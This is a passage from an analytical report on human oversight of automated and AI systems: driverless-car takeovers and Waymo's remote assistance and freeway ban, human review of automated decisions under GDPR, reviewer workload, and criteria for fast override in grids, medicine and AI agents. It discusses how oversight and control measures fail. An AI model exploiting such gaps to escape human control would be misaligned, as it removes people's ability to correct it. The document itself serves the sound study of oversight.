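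As with the nuclear crews, the average response time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control in situations that weren't urgent. A car under the UN rule would have begun to stop before some of these drivers were ready, which is acceptable only because the car can stop without them.

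Takeover time usually means the time until the driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off, but it takes longer to drive well again. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. A company that reports only the time to first contact with the wheel would leave out most of this period.

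Under the regulation, if the driver only takes hold of the wheel after a request to take over, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it hands over control. Looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors is enough. A driver who is holding the wheel can also take control by steering or braking firmly, although the car may reduce or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. Emergency braking stays enabled after the takeover. These rules reduce the danger from a startled driver, but someone can look at the road without yet understanding why the car issued the request.

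### How Waymo's remote assistance works

A driverless taxi may have nobody inside who can take over. Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the US, employs remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes their work. When the car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to an assistant, and the car uses or rejects the answer. The software steers and brakes throughout. Assistants don't monitor particular cars, so they normally learn of a problem only when a car sends them a question.

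In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They included a US-based team that handles collisions and deals with emergency services. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those abroad, so sending a question and receiving the answer takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in network time. The assistant takes longer to read the question, look at the scene and decide. If that takes, say, ten seconds, moving the assistant from abroad to the US shortens the response by only about 2%. The wait for a free assistant can be far longer than the network delay or the assistant's work, as happened in the backlog during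 the San Francisco power cut.

Network delay matters more if a person drives the car remotely, because every steering correction arrives late. Tesla, for example, lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the car moves 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. Waymo has published neither figure.

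### Senator Markey's questions to seven companies

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to say. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their answers, treats the refusals as evidence that the cars may be less autonomous than the companies suggest. The figure would also help outsiders judge whether the staff can keep up.

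The companies were more open about network delay, though not uniformly:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | Not in the report |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | Not in the report |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not in the report |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | Not in the report |
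| Zoox | Not in the report | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The report objects that each company sets its own limit, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance, which is what most of these companies provide. Several companies said their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically at the roadside, if they can't communicate with an assistant in time. This helps when the connection drops, provided the car can find a safe place to stop without advice.

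Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. They make up half its remote workforce and hold driving licences from the countries where they work, not American ones. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk. The concern is reasonable for questions that depend on local American traffic law, but the report has no data showing that these assistants make more mistakes than their American colleagues.

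All seven companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and the board hasn't yet determined the probable cause of the incident.

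The car's first action was right, and the human's answer led it to do the wrong thing. The car's ability to reject advice offers the least protection in the uncertain cases that the company employs assistants to handle. Software can reject an instruction to drive into an obstacle that its sensors clearly detect. But the car sent a question about the bus because its software hadn't determined the answer, so it presumably had little basis for rejecting the assistant's advice.

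Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US licence or received outdated images over a slow connection. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so distance is an unlikely explanation. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to remote staff. A better interface might have helped. Because a wrong "no" could have killed a child and a wrong "yes" would only have caused a short wait, the car could require stronger evidence for "no", such as a second assistant's agreement or a close-up of the stop arm.

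In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its signals were still active. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether Waymo's update to fix this behaviour was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

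### California's rules for emergencies

Remote assistance mostly begins with a question from the car. A firefighter who needs a car out of the way has to start from the other end. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an announcement from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes three ways to do this under rules it adopted on 28 April, some of which take effect in stages:

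- Companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds, over a two-way link.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Responders must have access to a manual override, which would let them move a car that is in the way, for example.

Unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, these rules set specific time limits. They suit problems like those San Francisco had during its power cut. But both limits apply to communication, so a company that answers in 29 seconds has met the first one even if its car blocks an ambulance for another ten minutes.

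The two-minute limit has a similar gap. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the draft after commenters complained that it went further than the underlying statute. The company now has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. Cars already inside must still leave, but the limit doesn't cover the time they take, which could be long if traffic is heavy or the road is blocked.

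The department also stopped requiring test companies to report every time a driver switches the automation off, because the counts gave little insight into safety. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. The change is sensible because a raw count doesn't distinguish a cautious driver's routine takeover from a narrow escape. The new rules also require data on stranded vehicles and hard braking, which may be more useful for understanding the consequences of failed oversight.

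A police officer can override a driver by holding up a hand, but this works on an automated car only if the car recognizes the signal and retains it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision that happened after a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall later that month.

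### The freeway suspension of November 2026

Human oversight was harder in a series of freeway incidents, because the cars were moving fast and often hadn't recognised the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. Its June recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the incidents to software that sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards and sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone.

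Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides later in the year. The NHTSA recall papers show that it also made changes to better identify planned construction zones and allow more remote assistance if a car entered one. But Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from California's freeways. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states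 too.

None of the controls meant for a single car fitted these situations well:

| Control | Difficulty on the freeway |
|---|---|
| Remote assistance | A car that hasn't recognised the closure has no reason to ask about it |
| 30-second answer | At 65 mph, a car travels about 870 metres in that time, and someone must call first |
| Two-minute order to leave an area | An official has to issue it, and a car can reach the workers well before the limit |
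| Manual override | Responders can't reach the controls while the car is moving |

Extra remote assistance may still have helped cars leave a construction zone sooner, but no published figures show whether it did. An order to avoid an area could also work if it came before the cars arrived. For planned roadworks, a reliable list of closures would keep cars away without an emergency official having to issue an order.

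The authority to restrict the whole service did work. The April rules let the DMV limit where a company's cars may drive, and the freeway ban was one such restriction. It came six days after the cars entered the closure on Route 101, far too late to have protected the workers there. It could only prevent further incidents, but it did so without anyone having to recognise each construction zone in time. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, the ban was oversight at the compliance level, made necessary by failures at the real-time level.

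Waymo can reasonably object that the suspension makes passengers less safe if they switch to cars with human drivers. Potter cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. But the 82% figure covers all its driverless driving, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are near freeway construction. Road workers also have little protection if a car enters their lane at speed, and the regulator had already seen one attempted fix fail.

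*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before driverless freeway rides can resume. Meanwhile, it is testing on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel who must watch the road constantly.

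## When is human review of decisions about people real?

A driverless car that enters a closed lane can reach the road workers within seconds. Decisions about benefits, credit, jobs, insurance and police custody usually leave more time for human review, because their harm builds up over days or weeks. A family whose housing benefit stops may miss the next rent payment and receive an eviction notice some weeks later. If the family loses its home, backdated payments won't necessarily get it back.

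There is usually enough time for someone to read the file properly. It matters most that they do so before the decision takes effect.

### Before or after the decision takes effect

*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, describes account blocks that no human reviewed beforehand. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked them if the low ratings persisted. Blocked drivers had no income from Uber. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

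Uber has appealed. According to Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, the company says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. A successful challenge can restore the account, but by then the driver may have gone weeks without pay. Blocking an account before a person reviews the case can be justified when the software suspects an ongoing fraud, since waiting could let it continue. There is hardly any reason to do so over persistently low ratings, because they accumulate slowly and waiting two more days for a person to read them would do Uber little harm.

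Review after the decision protects people better if the decision is suspended while they appeal. US courts have argued for decades about when the law should require something like this. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments, because an eligible person could otherwise lose the means to live while waiting. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. These benefits didn't depend on financial need, and a recipient who won would get full back pay, so the court treated the harm as reversible. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the Eldridge family had lost its home to foreclosure after the payments stopped.

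Suspending a decision during an appeal can cost money. Suppose a benefits office stops 1,000 payments of €800 a month on its software's advice. 300 people appeal, 100 of them rightly, and each appeal takes three months. If the payments stop at once, those 100 people each go without €2,400 that the office owes them. If the payments continue during the appeal, the office pays €480,000 to the 200 who weren't entitled to it and may not recover it all. Faster appeals reduce both losses. Neither arrangement helps anyone among the other 700 who was entitled to the money but didn't understand the letter, and only review before the decision covers everyone.

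Suspending a decision during review also helps only people who already have what the decision would take away. Suspending a job applicant's rejection doesn't give her the job, and the employer may fill the post before the review ends. Few employers will hold a post open for long, so applicants depend even more on someone checking the decision beforehand.

### What the law counts as human involvement

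Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that cutting off someone's earnings easily meets that threshold. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

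The normal rule therefore requires human involvement in the decision itself, while the exceptions allow it to come afterwards. Article 22 doesn't require the organisation to suspend the decision in the meantime. Hennis points out that the duty falls on the organisation that makes the decision, even if another company built the software. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider and the deployer have separate duties.

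In 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it harder for companies to get around the word "solely" by having an employee confirm every output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection from either company, because the bank could say that a human decided and the agency could say that it decided nothing.

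The test in the ruling is how much influence the score has, and an employee's signature doesn't settle that. The ruling doesn't specify how often a bank must depart from a score, or how long an employee must spend on a file, before the bank no longer draws strongly on the score. The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law, and EU governments agreed their negotiating position on that package in October 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

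The UK, by contrast, generally provides for human review after a decision. Since 5 February 2026, its version of the GDPR has generally allowed solely automated significant decisions, with tighter limits for those using sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under this ordinary safeguard, the person has to request a review, usually after the harm has begun.

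*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes a gap in these safeguards. They don't apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the AI's recommendation materially influenced the outcome. For public authorities, Huq would fill the gap with the rule from the *Tameside* case (1976), in which the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information he needs for a decision. Huq argues that an official who relies on a risk score must therefore ask whether the tool that produced it is suitable and reliable.

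This would be useful, since an official can know every fact in a file without knowing how often the score is wrong. But it is a weak check in court, because judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, questions whether that standard is enough for AI. The rule also doesn't cover private banks or employers.

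In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British law doesn't adequately protect people from such systems. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It also says that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" isn't enough (quoted in Crick, 2026), and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

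*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. Human review on request depends on this disclosure, because people who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to ask for it. The committee's proposals are only recommendations so far.

### A review that took 1.2 seconds

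In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that company doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, could reject claims without opening the patient's file. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and sent claims that didn't match to the doctors. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care.

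Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Even without observing a reviewer, we can tell that 1.2 seconds is too short to consider a patient's circumstances.

A few seconds can be enough for some checks. In the EDPS's example of a photograph of someone driving, confirming that it shows a driver takes a moment, but judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. Similarly, a reviewer can quickly confirm that two codes don't match, but needs more time to judge whether a patient needed a test that isn't on the list.

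### What reviewers catch and what they miss

With more time, reviewers can catch some errors. The best evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If the score for a child's risk of ending up in care was 18 or more, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros by mistake, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

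*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Staff saw a score of 11–15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Staff saw a score of 11–15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |
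| Tool marked the call as mandatory | 66% |
| Tool marked the call as mandatory only because of the error | 57% |

Staff would have treated the first two groups alike if they had simply followed the tool, but they investigated the underrated calls about twice as often. The social workers who then visited the families tended to agree with them, opening a case in more than half of the underrated calls but only 15% of the others. Staff also took the tool into account. Among calls with a truly high predicted risk, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

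The reviewers were much worse at catching scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, overrated calls showed no clear difference, and 57% of the wrongly marked calls still led to an investigation of the family. The supervisor rule may have contributed by making it easier to agree with a high score than to reject it.

The study is also retrospective, so it can't establish why staff did so well with the underrated calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. Staff could still open the county's records, where a family's history was correct even when the score didn't reflect it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. New employees who have always worked with a score may not do as well.

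A larger study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), found that human review gave much less protection. In its experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some got no AI advice, while others got recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their review did not remove the bias. With the fair system, their decisions were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, as the EDPS also reports, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

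The two results are compatible because the errors were of different kinds. In Allegheny County, a wrong score contradicted facts that staff could look up. But a discriminatory recommendation to reject a woman for a loan may be consistent with everything in her file, so it can look reasonable on its own. The pattern appears only when someone compares many cases, as with the small bleeds that the hospital's software missed.

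According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a tool Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the acceptance rates for Claude Code's prompts, that figure doesn't show whether people overruled the tool in the right cases.

### Whether oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, draws a more radical conclusion from such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they don't reliably spot bad recommendations and often overrule good ones. He concludes that the policies don't provide the protection they promise, and that the promise makes flawed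 tools look safe enough to use. An agency can answer criticism of a biased risk score by saying that an official always decides, and when something goes wrong, the official gets the blame.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show with evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green does not propose automating the decisions fully.

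One reply is that reviewers can serve purposes other than correcting errors. Crootof and colleagues, whose 2023 article Crick summarises, list roles such as justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it or slowing the process down. A benefits claimant may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to agencies that present the reviewer as a safeguard against errors.

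Johann Laux offers another reply, which is to accept that reviewers may be biased or careless and design institutions to account for it. His proposals, as set out by the EDPS, include written justifications for using a system, limited terms for overseers, decisions by several people, and a way to challenge the oversight in court. Laux concedes that these measures wouldn't make the systems free of risk. The Joint Research Centre's experiment exposes a weakness in group decisions, because a panel whose members all put the company first may be no fairer than one such employee.

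The EDPS takes a middle position but accepts much of Green's argument. It says that human review can't fix a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and that the law should prohibit such systems. For other systems, it recommends public evaluation and approval before use, in addition to human review. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the deployer to presume that the system is in effect making the decisions. The British committee also recommends prior approval for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

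Prior approval is better suited to catching the kind of bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, since an agency can run a tool on thousands of past cases and compare the results for men and women. But it might well have missed the fault in Allegheny County, which arose in the live database queries. Staff there noticed that particular families' risk scores were too low, and they could act the same day. Green is right that review is a poor reason to approve a flawed tool, but review can still limit the damage when a tool that deserved approval breaks down.

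### What the reviewer's screen and workload need

A common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent. A reviewer who has already written "eligible" has to notice that the software's answer is different, whereas one who sees "not eligible" first may look only for facts that support it.

The evidence on having people decide before they see an AI's advice is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting the advice, including having them decide first. Together these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed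 with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who judged first were less accurate once the AI had failed completely, because they gave up correct answers.

Judging first may therefore make reviewers more independent, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate. It is most useful where reviewers' own judgement is good and the software's errors have serious consequences. The form should also ask for a reason when reviewers abandon their first answer, since that was when the doctors went wrong, though this would not help if people just wrote "agree with system". None of these three experiments used benefit claims or job applications.

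The Allegheny results support two other features. The screen should link to the original records, so that a reviewer can see that a "0" for previous income support is wrong. Reviewers should also regularly decide some cases without a score, just as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to keep practising manual control. Accepting a score should take the same effort as overruling it, because a tired reviewer has a reason to agree if only an override needs a supervisor's signature.

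For serious decisions, the EDPS recommends that a second reviewer check the first. The second reviewer can work after the first, or in parallel without knowing the first one's answer. Parallel review takes the same amount of work and keeps the first judgement from influencing the second, but it won't help if both reviewers see the same misleading score before they decide.

Human review is real only if reviewers have enough time for each file. Suppose a file takes 15 minutes to review properly and a reviewer has seven hours a day. Each reviewer can then handle 28 files, so an office that receives 200 a day needs eight reviewers. With three, it can properly review only 84. The office could check a sample of the decisions instead, but the EDPS warns that sampling happens after the decisions have taken effect and doesn't help people whose files aren't selected.

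It would be better to divide the files by the harm a mistake would cause. If the software is allowed to grant benefits by itself and 120 of the 200 claims are clear approvals, three people can read the remaining 80 before any refusal goes out. Some of the automatic approvals will be wrong and will lose the office money. The office can try to recover that money later, but a family that is wrongly refused and loses its home may not be able to get it back.

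## Which applications most need fast override?

Few organisations can afford a trained operator for every application at every hour, so they have to decide where a fast override would prevent the most harm. A benefits office that can read every refusal before sending it needs careful reviewers more than a stop button. But a grid controller may have only an hour to prevent a blackout, and a missile battery crew may have a minute to decide whether a radar track is a friendly aircraft.

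### Five criteria

Five properties of an application matter most:

- Severity: the worst harm that is reasonably likely, from wasted work to a death.
- Reversibility: how much of that harm someone can undo afterwards.
- Speed: how short the time budget is.
- Scale: how many people one fault affects before anyone can step in.
- Recognisability: whether a person with the available display and training can tell that the application is wrong.

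Severity and scale determine how much protection is worth paying for. The other three mostly determine which kind will work. Roughly,

*harm prevented = H × r × t*

where *H* is the harm a fault would cause, *r* is the chance that the operator recognises the fault, and *t* is the chance that an operator who recognises it acts in time. Suppose a fault would cost €1 million. An operator who recognises half of such faults and is in time for 40% of those prevents €200,000 of damage on average. A better stop control that raises *t* to 80% doubles this. But if the operator recognises only one fault in 20, even an instant control would prevent just €50,000, and the money would be better spent on the display or on an automated guard.

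Copies of the same software share the same faults, so the scale of an error is easy to underestimate. While a tired radiologist misreads scans in one hospital, a bad update can cause the same mistake overnight in every hospital that installs it.

The table below shows roughly how the criteria apply to the main kinds of application. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates. Most applications need several protections, and the last column lists the one each should rely on most.

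| Application | Worst likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | Time budget | People affected by one fault | Can a person recognise the fault? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent that deletes data, pays or sends messages | Lost business, leaked data | Often not | Seconds | One to thousands | Yes, if the prompt shows the effect | Approval beforehand |
| Planned military strike | Deaths | No | Hours before launch, seconds after | A few to hundreds | Only with independent evidence | Approval beforehand |
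| Power grid early in a disturbance | Blackout | Partly | Minutes to hours | Millions | Yes, if the alarms work | Live interruption |
| Hospital scan queue | Death or disability | No | Minutes to hours | One patient, or all of them after a bad update | Often, by looking at the scan | Live interruption |
| Chatbot with a user in crisis | Death | No | Minutes to days | One per conversation | A trained person often can | Live interruption, once software has raised the alarm |
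| Moving car | Deaths | No | About a second | A few, but the whole fleet shares the fault | Often too late | Automated guards, human follow-up |
| Automated trading | Ruinous losses | Rarely | Under a second | A whole market | Too late | Automated guards, human follow-up |
| Power grid during a cascade | Blackout | Partly | Seconds | Millions | Too late | Automated guards, human follow-up |
| Insulin pump | Coma or death | Partly | Minutes to hours | One | Not while asleep | Automated guards, human follow-up |
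| Missile defence | Deaths | No | A minute or less | An aircrew or a base | Rarely in the time available | Automated guards, human follow-up |
| Decisions about jobs, credit or benefits | Lost income or home | Partly | Days to weeks | Thousands, if the error is systematic | Wrong facts yes, bias rarely | Unhurried review before a refusal takes effect |
| AI agent that edits files with a version history | Wasted work | Yes | Hours to days | A few | Usually | Unhurried review |

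A faster human override helps most for applications in the middle of the table, where the harm is severe and a person can recognise the fault and has minutes to act, rather than seconds or weeks. The fastest applications gain little from it.

Agents appear twice because the right protection depends on the action. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that two ways of operating a computer can look equally capable but differ in how much damage one mistake does and how easily someone can undo it. A typed command usually leaves a better record than a mouse click but can change far more at once. A click is still dangerous if it confirms a deletion. Since under 1% of agent actions appear irreversible, a company can require approval only for those and review the rest without time pressure.

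### Where the AI Act's list disagrees

The EU's AI Act sorts applications mainly by field of use, in Annex III, and by type of product, in Annex I. Set against the five criteria, the list is right about some applications and wrong about others:

| | Needs fast override or automated guards | Unhurried review is usually enough |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the Act | Safety components of power grids, emergency-patient triage, many medical devices | Exam grading, hiring, credit scoring |
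| Not high-risk, or outside the rules that apply directly | Agents with access to live databases, trading, cars, weapons, most companion chatbots | Spam filters, translation of routine documents |

The upper right cell is correct. A wrong credit score can do serious harm, and the Act's rules on data quality and accuracy address it. But a stop button adds little for an applicant who has already been refused. Reviewers with enough time would help more.

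The lower left cell is more worrying. Some of these applications, such as cars and trading, have their own rules. A coding agent that could delete a company's database in seconds often has none, while a recruitment agent counts as high-risk even though it leaves days for review.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act includes most of the five criteria, but not speed. When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, it must weigh how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how easily someone could correct the outcome, and whether a person could override it. The Commission can add uses only within the fields already listed, so adding trading or coding agents as their own fields would require new legislation.

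The advantage of sorting by field is that a company can usually tell in advance whether it is covered, whereas two engineers applying the five criteria could disagree about the time budget. A reasonable compromise would keep the list of fields to decide who has duties and use the criteria to decide which controls those duties require. This is compatible with Article 14, which requires measures to be commensurate with the risk, autonomy and context.

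### Infrastructure: an hour, then seconds

The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada shows how the time available to intervene in a single system can shrink (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, final report, 2004). The software involved wasn't AI.

Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without notice to the control room. Three major power lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41. The operators saw no alarms and didn't grasp how serious the situation was, even though people outside the control room phoned to report problems. Shortly before 16:06 another important line failed, and within about seven minutes the failures spread until some 50 million people had no electricity.

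According to the task force, cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had roughly an hour from the first major line failure, but they couldn't use it because a silent alarm system looked the same as a healthy grid, the failure Bainbridge had warned about 20 years earlier. After 16:06, only automatic relays could act quickly enough.

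An AI application that helps run a grid therefore needs protection in both phases. In the slow phase, operators need an override and a display that shows whether the monitoring is working. In the fast phase, guards that don't depend on the AI have to isolate the fault.

Operators may also hesitate because the intervention does harm. Cutting power to part of a city affects hospitals and traffic lights, and if it succeeds, nobody sees the blackout it prevented. The task force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they cut demand under approved guidelines. The EDPS wants the same protection for officials who override a risk score, but power operators need it settled beforehand because they have no time to ask a manager.

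### US rules for time-critical medical software

Medicine has applications in almost every part of the table, and US regulators have tried to separate them partly by time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports medical decisions as a device, unless the software meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains them. To escape regulation as a device, the software must

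1. not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace,
2. display, analyse or print medical information,
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional, and
4. let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The head-scan software analyses images, so it fails the first criterion and is a device regardless of how much time the radiologist has. An algorithm that doses insulin from continuous glucose readings also fails, because the FDA counts repeated readings as a pattern. The time available matters for software that meets the first criterion, such as a program that reads notes and occasional laboratory results and recommends immediate treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

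In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA said software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. The 2026 version moves that limitation to the fourth criterion, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026). The FDA now reasons that a professional may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is urgent. National Law Review found at least one passage that still places the problem under the third criterion. The practical result is the same under either criterion, and Covington describes the agency's overall approach as unchanged.

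I think the new reasoning is better because it connects regulation to whether a person can really check the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA has moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion as well. Both problems leave a doctor formally free to disagree but unlikely to do so.

The FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". A sepsis program that gives six hours' warning leaves far more time for review than one that gives ten minutes', but its provider can't be sure whether the program counts as time critical. A time budget, which compares the time needed for review with the time available, would supply a test. If a doctor needs 15 minutes to review the records, independent review is impossible when treatment must start within ten minutes but possible when treatment can wait two hours, provided the doctor is free.

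Software classed as a medical device must meet the FDA's device requirements, which for many products include a review before sale, but that status doesn't create an override. The reasoning is similar to that behind the nuclear rule for the first half hour. If nobody can check the software in time, more of the checking has to happen earlier.

### How an insulin pump hands control back

The patient operates an automated insulin pump and is asleep for about a third of the day. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading roughly every five minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin. Too little insulin usually does harm over hours, but too much can cause a seizure or coma sooner. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, although sugar counteracts its effect.

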